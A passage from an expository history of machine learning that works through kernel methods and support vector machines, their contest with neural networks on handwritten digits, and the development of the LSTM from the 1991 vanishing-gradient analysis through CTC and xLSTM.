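With the soft margin as written above, the only change is an upper limit, α_i ≤ C. To classify a new example x, the program computes

f(x) = Σ_i α_i y_i (x_i·x) + b

The examples now appear only in inner products, both in training and in use, so Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, could replace every inner product with a kernel K(x_i, x), a step now known as the kernel trick. The Soviet researchers Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer had already used such functions for pattern recognition in 1964, but without maximizing the margin.

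A kernel is an inner product in a different set of coordinates. For two inputs, the quadratic kernel K(u, v) = (1 + u·v)² multiplies out to

1 + 2u₁v₁ + 2u₂v₂ + u₁²v₁² + u₂²v₂² + 2u₁u₂v₁v₂

This is the ordinary inner product of φ(u) and φ(v), where φ(u) = (1, √2u₁, √2u₂, u₁², u₂², √2u₁u₂). A straight boundary in these six coordinates can be a curve in the original two.

The classic test is XOR, which no straight line can solve. The points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the label +1, and the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the label −1. With the quadratic kernel, each point has a similarity of (1 + 2)² = 9 to itself. Its similarity to each of the other three is 1, since the inner products are 0 or −2 and both (1 + 0)² and (1 − 2)² equal 1. By symmetry all four multipliers have the same value a, and the dual problem becomes

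maximize 4a − ½a² (4 × 9 − 4) = 4a − 16a²

The maximum is at a = 1/8. Putting this into the formula for f, with b = 0, gives

f(x) = ⅛ [ (1 + x₁ − x₂)² + (1 − x₁ + x₂)² − (1 + x₁ + x₂)² − (1 − x₁ − x₂)² ] = −x₁x₂

The result is +1 on the two positive points and −1 on the two negative ones. The classifier has learned the product of the inputs, although the program never computed the six coordinates.

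The saving is trivial in this example but enormous for images. Cortes and Vapnik estimated that a kernel of degree 4 corresponds to about a billion coordinates for a 256-pixel digit. Computing the kernel takes 256 multiplications and one fourth power. Meila (2023), in *Support Vector Machines and Kernel Machines*, tells students that they can choose very many dimensions "without any penalty on the optimization cost". The Gaussian kernel, K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), corresponds to infinitely many coordinates. It equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

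### Why researchers liked it

Boser and colleagues point out that the dual problem has no local optima where a program could get stuck, and that its solution is normally unique. Two people with the same data, kernel and C would therefore get the same classifier, whereas a neural network's result depends on its random initial weights and on when training stops.

Users also had less to tune, since they only had to pick a kernel, its degree or width, and C. On the zip-code digits, Cortes and Vapnik found that the exact degree of a polynomial kernel hardly mattered. The test error was 4.7% for degree 2 and between 4.2% and 4.4% for degrees 3 to 7, even though the number of coordinates rose from about 33,000 at degree 2 to about 10¹⁶ at degree 7. In a separate benchmark on 60,000 digits that lasted only two weeks, they had time for one type of classifier, chose degree 4 and got an error of 1.1%.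 LeNet-4, which the neural network group had developed through a series of experiments, also got 1.1%.

Training was also fast. On the zip-code digits, Boser and colleagues needed less than five minutes on a workstation to find each separating surface, so ten surfaces, one for each digit, would take less than 50 minutes. The 1989 network had taken three days on an older machine. Cortes and Vapnik report that even their slowest run was faster than training LeNet-1. They give LeNet-1's error on these digits as 5.1%, higher than that of every kernel of degree 2 or more, but the comparison slightly favours their method because they had centred, straightened and smoothed the images.

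The program also identified suspicious examples, since those with the largest α_i tend to be mislabelled or illegible. A person can check these by hand, and Boser and colleagues used this method to clean their data.

Finally, the support vector machine had a theory of why it should work on new examples. One part of it takes only a few steps. Remove one example from the training set, train on the rest, and test the result on the removed example. If the example was not a support vector, the boundary stays the same and the classifier gets the example right. Only support vectors can produce errors, so for separable data

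expected error ≤ expected number of support vectors / number of training examples

The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, which explains how a classifier with 10¹⁶ of them can avoid memorizing its data. But the bound is loose. For the digit 9 in the 60,000-digit benchmark, Cortes and Vapnik list 2,765 support vectors, which gives a bound of 4.6%. The classifier made 63 errors on 10,000 test digits, or 0.63%. Researchers therefore had good reason to expect a low error, but they could not use the bound to choose between two good classifiers.

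### The cost of comparing every pair

The dual problem contains the similarity of every pair of examples. For n examples, these similarities form the kernel matrix, which has n² entries. With 60,000 digits, that makes 3.6 billion entries, or about 29 GB at 8 bytes each, more than any workstation of the 1990s could hold in memory. The digits themselves take up about 24 MB, so the matrix is 1,200 times larger than the data.

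Boser and colleagues avoided the full table by training in chunks. The program solves the problem for a first portion of the data, discards everything except the support vectors, adds the examples from the next portion that violate the margin, and solves again. This works if there are few support vectors. The 2,765 examples for the digit 9 need a table of only about 61 MB. On noisy problems, a fixed share of the examples violates the margin, so the table still grows with the square of the number of examples.

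John Platt of Microsoft Research, later one of the co-authors of the 2003 paper on elastic distortions, reduced the chunk to its smallest possible size in 1998. His method, sequential minimal optimization (SMO), changes two multipliers at a time. It cannot change one alone, because that would break the condition Σ α_i y_i = 0. With two, the problem is a parabola in one unknown, and a formula gives its top:

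α₂ ← α₂ + y₂ (E₁ − E₂) / (K₁₁ + K₂₂ − 2K₁₂)

Here E_i = f(x_i) − y_i is the current error on example i, and K₁₂ is the similarity of the two examples. The program cuts α₂ back if it leaves the permitted range, then adjusts α₁ to restore the condition. In the XOR example, all the multipliers start at zero. If the first step uses one positive and one negative point, the errors are −1 and +1 and the denominator is 9 + 9 − 2 = 16, so both multipliers move to 2/16 = 1/8, the correct value. A second step with the other two points completes the solution. Real problems take many thousands of steps, but the program never has to store the full table and needs no specialized optimization software.

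SMO solved the memory problem better than the time problem, because the program still had to compute a large share of the similarities. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht got around the table altogether in 2007 with random features. For the Gaussian kernel, their method draws D random vectors ω_k from a bell curve and D random angles β_k, and describes each example by D new numbers:

z_k(x) = √(2/D) · cos(ω_k·x + β_k)

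The inner product of z(u) and z(v) is then approximately K(u, v), with an error that shrinks as 1/√D. A plain linear classifier trained on the new numbers closely approximates the kernel machine. With D = 2,000, the 60,000 digits need 120 million numbers, or just under 1 GB, and a program that handles one example at a time does not have to store them all. Training time grows in proportion to n instead of n².

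The result is a neural network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never change. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons from around 1960 had the same structure, because nobody then knew how to train the hidden layer. By 2007, fast kernel methods and neural networks therefore differed mainly in whether the program trained that layer.

### The contest on handwritten digits

Support vector machines and neural networks were close in accuracy on MNIST, but support vector machines needed far more computation to read each digit, because they compared it with every support vector. The ten classifiers in Burges and Schölkopf's *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines* had 19,523 support vectors in total. Each comparison took up to 784 multiplications, which explains the paper's figure of about 14 million multiply-adds per digit, 40 times its figure for LeNet-5.

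They tried to close both gaps. To improve accuracy, they used the fact that a digit shifted by a pixel is still the same digit. They shifted the support vectors, the only examples that affect the boundary, by a pixel in each direction and trained again on the shifted copies. Shifting all 60,000 digits would have made training very slow. The error fell from 1.4% to 1.0%, and training took about twice as long in total. But the new classifiers had more than twice as many support vectors, which made them slower to run.

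To restore the speed, they replaced the 44,444 support vectors with a reduced set of 890 invented images chosen to give nearly the same boundary. Finding these images meant adjusting up to about 50,000 numbers by a form of gradient descent, which they stopped when progress became too slow. The fast version therefore no longer had the guarantee of a single optimum, and its invented images were in effect a trained hidden layer.

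| Classifier | Test error | Multiply-adds per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 1.4% | about 14 million |
| The same with shifted support vectors | 1.0% | about twice as many |
| The same with the reduced set | 1.1% | about 650,000 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% | about 350,000 |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% | about 450,000 |

Burges and Schölkopf conceded that support vector machines were "not in this league yet", but added that a different kernel had since cut the error to 0.8%, matching LeNet-5 trained on distorted digits. In 2002 a more thorough use of shifted examples reduced it to 0.56%, the lowest error reported on MNIST at the time. A year later Simard and colleagues reached 0.4% with a convolutional network and elastic distortions, which meant 16 fewer misclassified test digits.

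Most of these improvements came from building knowledge about images into the classifier. The basic support vector machine had none built in, so the fair comparison is with fully connected networks, which performed nearly as well. *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* (LeCun, 2007) lists error rates of 1.4% for a Gaussian support vector machine and 1.5% to 1.6% for plain networks.

Researchers could also build knowledge of images into kernel methods by designing the input features by hand. *Handwritten Digit Classification* reports an error rate of 0.79% for a simple kernel machine with improved features. This machine ran about as fast as the neural networks and was easier to train.

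Competition from kernel methods also helped neural networks. LeCun and colleagues recall that Bell Labs developed the maximum-margin classifier partly to improve on LeNet-1, and that the classifier's success prompted the search that led to LeNet-4 and LeNet-5.

### Bengio and LeCun's objection

Digit images are small and centred, with a plain background. Bengio and LeCun argued in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007) that kernel methods would fail on harder perception problems.

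A kernel machine is shallow, with a single layer of fixed comparisons to stored examples followed by a weighted sum. Theorems show that such a machine can approximate any function, but they do not limit how many stored examples it needs. LeCun illustrated the value of depth with parity, which is whether a string of N bits contains an odd number of ones. A tree of N − 1 XOR gates can compute parity because each gate reuses the results of the gates below it, while a circuit with only two layers needs a number of gates that grows exponentially with N. Depth reduces the computation needed whenever a problem can be built up from intermediate results, and Bengio and LeCun thought that vision and language were such problems.

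The other reason applies to local kernels such as the Gaussian, where the nearest stored examples dominate the answer. These kernels suit functions that change slowly from one example to the next. Parity is the opposite extreme, because flipping any one bit reverses the answer, so the nearest neighbours of every string are all in the other class. Photographs have a milder form of the problem. An object that can appear in 400 positions, at 10 sizes and in 18 orientations has 72,000 appearances, even if the lighting and background stay the same. A learner that compares whole images needs stored examples near most of these appearances. LeCun (2006) wrote that such methods would need "an impractically large number of templates".

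LeCun's main evidence was an experiment that used 291,600 pairs of images from two cameras for training and 58,320 for testing. The objects were off-centre and in front of cluttered backgrounds.

| Classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine with Gaussian kernel | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network | 7.8% |
| Convolutional network with a support vector machine as its last layer | 5.9% |

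In the last row, the support vector machine did very well once it compared features that a network had learned instead of raw pixels, so the problem was the fixed comparison of pixels, not the maximum margin. The gap was much smaller on an easier set of centred objects of uniform size, 11.6% against 5.8%.

Supporters of kernel methods could reply that few people would have applied a Gaussian kernel to raw pixels in a serious vision system, and that they would have designed features by hand first. Bengio and LeCun admitted that this was "very attractive in the short term" because it gave quick results from little labelled data, but they objected that someone has to repeat the work for every new task. Supporters could also point out that the argument against shallow machines applied equally to networks with one hidden layer, which most neural network researchers were using, and that deep networks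 were notoriously hard to train. Bengio and LeCun accepted both points.

Choosing a better kernel is a weaker reply. The quadratic kernel solved XOR, which is parity for two bits, because one of its coordinates is the product x₁x₂. Parity for N bits needs the product of all N inputs, so a polynomial kernel needs a degree of at least N. That kernel also contains a huge number of other products, and the machine needs examples to find which one matters. A kernel built around the right product would let a machine learn parity at once, but its designer would need to know the answer in advance.

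Hand-designed features continued to work well for five years, and systems that used them won the ImageNet competitions of 2010 and 2011. AlexNet's victory in 2012 then matched Bengio and LeCun's prediction. Trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, the deep network learned better features than specialists had designed, and image-recognition researchers soon abandoned hand-designed features. The result is strong evidence for learned features at that scale but weaker evidence about depth alone, because AlexNet also used convolution, distorted training images and more computing power than its rivals. A full kernel matrix for 1.2 million photographs would have taken up about 11.5 TB, so nobody compared AlexNet with a standard kernel machine on equal terms.

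### Kernel methods since 2012

Kernel methods remain in use where data are scarce or expensive. The most common form is probably the Gaussian process, which uses a kernel to predict a value and its uncertainty. Engineers use it to decide which costly experiment to run next, geologists to estimate ore between boreholes, and chemists to approximate the forces between atoms from a small number of quantum calculations. Support vector machines are still a reasonable choice for datasets of a few hundred or a few thousand examples with good features, as in many biological studies.

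The theory behind support vector machines has influenced neural networks more than the classifiers themselves have. In 2007 LeCun credited support vector machines with the lesson that a network should be much larger than the problem requires, with its effective capacity limited by other means. He had noticed that gradient descent was unreliable on networks just large enough for the problem but gave very consistent results on larger ones.

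Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler provided a mathematical explanation in 2018 with the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, each weight has to move only a tiny distance from its random start to fit the training data. Over such distances the output is almost a straight-line function of the weights:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w⁰) + Σ_k (w_k − w⁰_k) · ∂f(x; w⁰)/∂w_k

The slopes ∂f/∂w_k stay nearly constant during training and act like the coordinates φ(x) of a kernel machine. The kernel is their inner product:

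K(u, v) = Σ_k ∂f(u)/∂w_k · ∂f(v)/∂w_k

If the weights are scaled suitably, then in the limit of infinite width, training the network by gradient descent on the squared error is the same as fitting a kernel method with this K. Gradient descent then has no poor local minima to get stuck in, provided K distinguishes all the training examples.

This kernel comes from a deep network, which partly resolves the 2007 objection because it shows that a kernel can have depth and convolution built in. But the kernel is still fixed before training, so a network in this limit learns no new features. Trained networks of ordinary width usually do better on images than their own tangent kernels, most likely because they learn features. The theory therefore explains the accuracy of large networks less well than it explains why they are easy to train.

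### What small machines favoured

The advantage of kernel methods depended on the size of the dataset, and training times on zip-code digits give a rough estimate of the size at which it would have ended. The 1989 network took three days to train, about 86 times the support vector machine's upper limit of 50 minutes. Three years of hardware improvements probably account for a factor of 3.5, which leaves about 25. If the kernel method's training time grows with the square of the number of examples and the network's grows in proportion to it, the two would take equally long with 25 times as many examples, or about 180,000.

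This estimate comes from two runs and assumes quadratic growth, though the true growth depends on the data and the training method. It puts the zip codes and MNIST in the range where kernel methods trained faster, and LeCun's 291,600 image pairs and ImageNet in the range where neural networks did. Most datasets of the 1990s were far smaller than 180,000 examples. A researcher who compared the two methods on them would have found that the kernel method was about as accurate, trained much faster and had fewer settings to adjust, and would sensibly have chosen it.

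Scarce computing power only partly explains the appeal of kernel methods. Bengio and LeCun thought that the preference for problems with a single optimum had steered research, and LeCun joked about an epidemic of "convexivitis" at NIPS. Researchers who valued proofs would have liked support vector machines even if they had faster computers. Kernel methods saved computation mainly in training and repeated attempts, where a researcher with one workstation uses most of the available computing power. To read a digit, however, the basic version needed 40 times as much arithmetic as LeNet-5.

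## The LSTM, a solution found by analysis and tested on toy problems

Kernel machines and convolutional networks took in a digit as one image of fixed size, but speech and text are sequences of varying length, and the meaning of one element can depend on another much earlier in the sequence. Recurrent networks can handle such sequences in principle, but around 1990 they learned almost nothing about how events more than about ten steps apart were related. Sepp Hochreiter, a student at the Technical University of Munich, explained why in his 1991 diploma thesis. In 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution, long short-term memory (LSTM), which became a standard method for speech recognition and machine translation in the mid-2010s.

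### Networks that feed back into themselves

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time. At each step, its hidden units receive the new element and also their own outputs from the step before:

s_t = W·h_{t−1} + U·x_t  and  h_t = f(s_t)

Here x_t is the element at step t, h_t is the list of hidden outputs, and W and U are tables of weights. The weights are the same at every step, so one network can read 10 elements or 1,000. This is weight sharing again, across time steps instead of across an image.

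The usual training method, backpropagation through time, makes one copy of the network for each time step, stacks the copies like layers and runs ordinary backpropagation through the stack. A sequence of 100 elements gives a network 100 layers deep. Real-time recurrent learning instead carries the slopes forward as it processes the sequence. It needs no stack of copies, but each step takes much more computation.

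### Why the error signal vanishes

Take a single hidden unit that feeds back into itself with weight w, and let g_t be the effect of its total s_t on an error at the end of the sequence. Going back one step multiplies the signal by a slope and a weight, and going back T steps does so T times:

g_{t−1} = f′(s_{t−1}) · w · g_t

g_{t−T} = g_t · Π_{m=1…T} [ f′(s_{t−m}) · w ]

A signal keeps its size at each step only if the factor is exactly 1. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the signal to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow about 14,000-fold and the weights swing back and forth.

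Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, set out the argument of the 1991 thesis for the logistic curve, then the usual choice for f. Its slope never exceeds 0.25, so the factor stays below 1 for any weight smaller than 4. Larger weights generally don't help, because they push the unit onto the flat part of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either. It enlarges the signals from recent and distant events alike, and the recent ones still dominate. With n units the signal travels back along many paths at once, but if no weight is larger than w_max, the total is still at most

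n · (n · w_max / 4)^T

With 10 units and weights up to 0.2, that is 10 × 0.5^T, or about 0.00001 after 20 steps.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi published a similar analysis in 1994 and described the problem as a trade-off between holding on to information and learning by gradient descent. For example, if f is the tanh curve, which runs from −1 to 1, and w = 2, the unit settles at about 0.96 or −0.96 without further input. It returns there after a small disturbance, so it can store one bit reliably. But at those points the factor f′(s)·w is only about 0.17. This small factor makes disturbances die away, but it also shrinks the error signal at each step, so that less than a ten-millionth of it is left after ten steps.

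Exploding signals proved easier to fix than vanishing ones. In *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013) recommended scaling down any gradient above a set size, which takes a line or two of code.

Faster computers would not have helped much with vanishing signals. Suppose the signal is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and learning slows in proportion as it shrinks. A computer twice as fast could then bridge six or seven more steps, and the twelve doublings in speed between 1990 and 2010 would add about 80 steps in total.

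### A cell that keeps its contents

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started from the condition for a constant error signal, f′(s)·w = 1 at every step. A unit meets this condition if f(s) = s and the weight of its connection to itself is fixed at 1. They called this unit the constant error carousel. It keeps its value until something adds to it, and an error signal can circulate inside it indefinitely without shrinking.

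On its own, such a unit works badly. The weight on an incoming connection has to let the important element in and also keep later, irrelevant elements out, so training pushes it in contradictory directions. The outgoing weight has the same problem, because it must deliver the stored value when the network needs it and otherwise avoid disturbing the rest of the network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore put a gate on each side, a unit with outputs between 0 and 1 that multiplies whatever passes through. A memory cell in the 1997 form computes

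i_t = σ(weighted sum)  (input gate)

o_t = σ(weighted sum)  (output gate)

z_t = 4σ(weighted sum) − 2  (new content, between −2 and 2)

c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t · z_t  (cell state)

y_t = o_t · (2σ(c_t) − 1)  (output)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve. Each of the three weighted sums has its own weights, and draws on the current input and on the previous outputs of the hidden layer. The gates therefore learn from examples when to open.

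In a two-step example, one cell starts at c₀ = 0 and receives an important element at step 1 and a strong distraction at step 2. The weighted sums are set by hand to 4 for an open gate and −4 for a closed one.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum for the new content | 1 | −3 |
| New content z | 0.924 | −1.810 |
| Input gate i | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Cell state c | 0.908 | 0.875 |
| Output gate o | 0.018 | 0.982 |
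| Output y | 0.008 | 0.404 |

The distraction is twice as large as the stored value but changes it by less than 4%. If there is an error in the output at step 2, the error signal shrinks to 0.41 of its size on its way into the cell, because of the output gate and the slope of the output curve. It passes unchanged from c₂ to c₁. As the signal leaves the cell, the input gate and the slope of the content curve together multiply it by 0.77 at step 1 and by 0.003 at step 2. The error signal that reaches the important element is therefore about 240 times as strong as the one that reaches the distraction.

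In this example, a hundred such distractions in a row, each adding −0.033 to the cell, would still move its value from 0.91 to about −2.3. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber knew of this drift and countered it by starting the input gates nearly closed.

They also cut off error signals that leave a cell, so signals pass back to earlier steps only through the carousel. This keeps the arithmetic per step proportional to the number of weights and the memory needed independent of the sequence's length. The few experiments they ran with the complete gradient gave about the same results, because signals outside the cells vanish anyway.

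A cell in the 1997 form can only add to its state. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that the state can grow without limit on a continuous stream, where nothing marks the end of one sequence and the start of the next. They added a third gate:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · z_t

If the forget gate were 0.018 at a third step in the example and nothing were added to the state, the state would fall from 0.875 to 0.016 and the cell could be reused. Gers and colleagues report that the original LSTM failed on continual versions of standard test problems, as did every other algorithm they tried, and that LSTM with forget gates solved them easily. With a forget gate, however, the error signal is multiplied at each step by f_t instead of 1. If f_t is 0.99, 37% of the signal remains after 100 steps but only 0.004% after 1,000, so the network has to learn to keep the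 gate almost fully open for as long as the cell's contents are needed.

### The experiments of 1997

All six experiments in the 1997 paper used artificial sequences. In the hardest version of the second experiment, the network receives one of two symbols near the start, then at least 1,000 random distractors, then a trigger, and must output the early symbol. In the adding problem, each element of the sequence consists of a random number and a marker, and after the last element the network must output the sum of the two marked numbers. In another task, the network must identify the order in which three widely separated symbols appeared.

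Hochreiter and Schmidhuber give no running times, but the training compute can be roughly estimated from their network sizes, sequence lengths and numbers of training sequences, assuming six operations per weight per time step, as in the earlier estimates. The time lag is the shortest gap between the last relevant element and the moment the network must answer. In the Reber and two-sequence tasks, it is measured instead from the early symbol that the network must remember.

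| Task | Time lag | Weights | Sequences until success | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded Reber grammar | 9 | 276 | 8,440 | about 10⁸ |
| Two nearly identical sequences | 100 | 10,504 | 5,040 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Random distractors | 1,000 | 6,064 | 49,000 | 2 × 10¹² |
| Adding, at least 100 elements | 50 | 93 | 74,000 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Adding, at least 1,000 elements | 500 | 93 | 853,000 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
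| Multiplying, at least 100 elements | 50 | 93 | 1,273,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Order of three symbols | 24 | 308 | 571,100 | 10¹¹ |

The figure for random distractors is an upper limit, because all but one of the 1,004 inputs are zero at any moment, and a program that skipped the zeros would need less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Even without skipping them, the run would have taken less than two days at the computing speed achieved in training LeNet-5, and the long adding problem would have taken about half a day.

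The first task is a standard benchmark in which the network must predict the next letter of strings generated by a small grammar and, near the end, recall the second letter. The lag is short enough that older methods had a chance of learning it. LSTM failed in only two of 150 trials. The results for the other methods came from other papers. Recurrent cascade-correlation, which adds units during training, succeeded in half its trials after 182,000 strings, and Elman's simple recurrent network never succeeded, even after 200,000. Real-time recurrent learning sometimes succeeded, but needed at least 25,000 strings.

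The differences grew with the lag. On the two nearly identical sequences, real-time recurrent learning succeeded in up to 78% of trials at a lag of 4 and in none at a lag of 10. At a lag of 100, backpropagation through time failed too. Schmidhuber's earlier method, the neural sequence chunker, which compresses the predictable parts of a sequence, succeeded in a third of its trials. The chunker failed completely when random symbols replaced the predictable ones, but LSTM still succeeded in every trial, after 5,680 sequences on average.

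At a lag of 100, backpropagation through time never reached the target, so the compute-equivalent gain of LSTM over it is undefined. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber stopped the competing methods after five million sequences, citing limited computation time, while LSTM needed 5,040 with a network of almost the same size. Within the limits of the experiment, the gain was therefore at least about 1,000-fold. The failed trials probably used far more computing power than LSTM's successful ones.

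Hochreiter and Schmidhuber were unusually frank about how easily toy problems can be rigged. They had found that they could solve several published benchmarks faster by guessing, which meant drawing all the weights at random until the network worked, than with the algorithms designed for them. On a sequence problem from Bengio, Simard and Frasconi's 1994 paper, guessing also beat LSTM. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore chose most of their own tasks so that guessing would fail, by requiring either many weights or very precise ones. They also listed tasks that LSTM fails at, such as parity over 500 steps. LSTM fails at these because getting part of the answer right does not reduce the error.

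Small machines were sufficient because the time lag, which made the tasks difficult, could be increased without enlarging the network. The theory had already identified the lag as the quantity to vary, and a network of 93 weights could be tested on a lag of 500 steps. Convolutional networks could not be proven on a similarly small scale, since their advantage over hand-designed features became decisive only with about a million photographs. The 1997 results are strong evidence that LSTM removed the obstacle Hochreiter had diagnosed, but no evidence that this obstacle had held back speech recognition. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber left tests on real data to future work.

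### Speech and handwriting on small networks

Alex Graves and Schmidhuber applied LSTM to recorded speech in 2005. Their bidirectional LSTM runs one network forwards over the recording and another backwards. The output units receive both results, so they can use the sounds before and after the current one. On TIMIT, a collection of short English sentences with every speech sound labelled, it classified about 70% of the time frames correctly. A bidirectional network of ordinary recurrent units got 69%, so on this task reading in both directions helped more than the memory cells did.

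Transcribing speech takes more than labelling single frames, because a speaker may hold one sound for 5 frames or 20. Before a network could learn from the training data, somebody had to mark where each sound began and ended. Systems of the time usually left the alignment to a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of how one sound follows another. In 2006, Graves, Santiago Fernández, Faustino Gomez and Schmidhuber removed the need for marked boundaries with connectionist temporal classification (CTC).

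CTC adds one extra output, the blank, meaning "no new label here". In each frame the network gives a probability to every label and to the blank. A path picks one of these per frame, and CTC turns it into a transcription by merging repeats and then deleting blanks, so that AA, A– and –A all become A. The probability of a transcription is the sum over all paths that produce it. With two frames, and probabilities for A of 0.6 and 0.3, this gives

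P(A) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of frames, but the program doesn't have to list them. It writes the transcription with blanks before, between and after the labels, and computes the total probability α_t(s) of having reached symbol s of this extended string by frame t:

α_t(s) = [ α_{t−1}(s) + α_{t−1}(s−1) + α_{t−1}(s−2) ] · p_t(s)

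Here p_t(s) is the network's probability for that symbol in frame t. The third term applies only when a path may skip the blank between two different labels. A matching pass from the end of the recording supplies the slopes at the network's outputs, and ordinary backpropagation uses them to compute the slopes for the weights.

On TIMIT, a bidirectional LSTM trained with CTC had an error rate of 30.5% in identifying the sequence of sounds, compared with 35.2% for a conventional hidden Markov model and 31.6% for the best hybrid of LSTM and hidden Markov model. The network had about 115,000 weights, and TIMIT's training set holds roughly four hours of speech. At 100 frames a second, one pass through it took about 10¹² operations, so a hundred passes would take only about 10¹⁴.

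Graves and Schmidhuber extended LSTM to two dimensions to process images of handwriting. Each cell receives the states of its neighbours above and beside it. In 2009, two-dimensional LSTMs trained with CTC won three contests at the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition, on Arabic, French and Persian handwriting.

### Sixteen to nineteen years to wide use

Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Geoffrey Hinton reported an error rate of 17.7% on TIMIT in 2013 with several layers of bidirectional LSTM. The figure is not quite comparable with the 2006 one, because the later test merged similar sounds, but it persuaded many speech researchers. Google announced in 2015 that its voice search used LSTM networks trained with CTC. In translation, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le showed in 2014 that one LSTM could read a sentence and another could write its translation, and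 Google moved its translation service to LSTM in 2016. The speech work came 16 to 18 years after the 1997 LSTM paper, and the translation work 17 to 19 years after it. Both intervals are six years longer if counted from the 1991 diagnosis.

Some of the delay came from missing methods, since the forget gate was not introduced until 2000 and CTC not until 2006. The lack of computing power probably explains more of it. A speech recognizer with 10 million weights and 2,000 hours of recordings, modest by the standards of 2015, needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations for one pass through the data. At the speed of LeNet-5's training in 1998, that pass would have taken more than a century. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le trained their translation network for about ten days on eight graphics processors. This probably took between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times as many as the long adding problem.

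The 1991 diagnosis saved researchers a great deal of experimental compute. Without it, they would have had a method that failed for no visible reason and a huge number of possible changes to try. But neither analysis nor toy problems could have shown how good a large LSTM would be at translation.

In 2015, Klaus Greff, Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues tested how well the LSTM's design had been chosen by comparing the standard version with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music. The study took 5,400 training runs and about 15 years of processor time, more than a small group in the 1990s could have used. No variant was clearly better than the standard design. The forget gate, which the 1997 cell lacked, and the activation function on the cell's output mattered most, while merging the input and forget gates did little harm. The gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative from 2014, merges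 gates in a similar way and usually performs about as well as the LSTM. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018) removed every gate except the forget gate in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had thus found a design that was hard to improve by changing one part at a time, but simpler designs also worked. The comparison used networks and datasets of moderate size, so it could not show what would limit an LSTM with hundreds of millions of weights.

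### The LSTM rebuilt at modern scale

From 2017 the Transformer replaced the LSTM in language processing. It compares every element of a text with the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, just as a kernel matrix grows with the square of the number of examples. But a graphics processor can train a Transformer on all positions of a text at once, while an LSTM must process them in order. Hochreiter's group in Linz and his company NXAI have since revised the LSTM to see how well it can perform under modern conditions.

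In *xLSTM*, Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) name three weaknesses of the old LSTM design: a stored value is hard to replace when a more relevant one arrives, each cell holds only one number, and the steps have to run in order. Their first remedy is to make the input gate exponential, so that its value can exceed 1, and to divide the result by a running total of the gate values. Suppose a cell holds 0.2 with a weight of 1, and a more relevant value of 0.9 arrives with a gate value of e³ ≈ 20. The cell then holds (0.2 + 20 × 0.9) / 21 ≈ 0.87, so the new value has almost entirely replaced the old one.

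The second remedy replaces the single number with a square table C, in which the network stores a list of numbers v under a key k and retrieves it with a query q:

C_t = f_t · C_{t−1} + i_t · v_t k_tᵀ  and  retrieved value ∝ C_t q_t

If q resembles k, the product is close to v. These cells also drop the connections from the hidden layer's previous outputs to its gates and inputs, so a program can compute all time steps in parallel.

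Pöppel and colleagues converted an ordinary LSTM step by step and trained every version on 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to measure what each change contributes. They scored each version by its perplexity. A perplexity of 13 corresponds to the uncertainty of picking the next token from 13 equally likely ones.

| Version | Weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM in many layers | 608 million | 2,418 |
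| With skip connections and normalization | 506 million | 35.5 |
| With additional wide layers | 506 million | 26.0 |
| With exponential gates | 427 million | 17.7 |
| With table memory in seven of eight blocks | 408 million | 13.5 |
| Transformer (Llama design) | 407 million | 14.3 |

The first row probably reflects a failed training run more than the value of the old cell. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, fixed most of the problem. They preserve a signal passing down through the layers, much as the carousel preserves one passing back through time. Even with this help, the old cell performed far worse than the Transformer, and the two new components closed the gap. By the usual estimate, each of the later runs took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly 100 million times as many as the long adding problem.

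The parallel version failed at parity, a task the old LSTM could solve. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, Pöppel and colleagues measured 1.0 for the ordinary LSTM, 0.03 for the Transformer and 0.04 for a network made only of the new parallel cells. Parity requires a network to update its state based on its current state, and the parallel cells lack the feedback connections to do this. Mixing in some cells that have these connections raised the score to 1.0.

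Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, then tested whether the advantage lasts as models grow. They compared 380 runs of xLSTM with 292 of a Transformer, with 80 million to 7 billion weights and up to 8.5 × 10²² operations per run. xLSTM predicted text better than the Transformer at every level of training compute. They attribute this to its memory, which needs less arithmetic than comparing all pairs of tokens and so leaves more compute for a larger network. With an input of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM also produced its first word in 30 to 50% less time than a Transformer of the same size.

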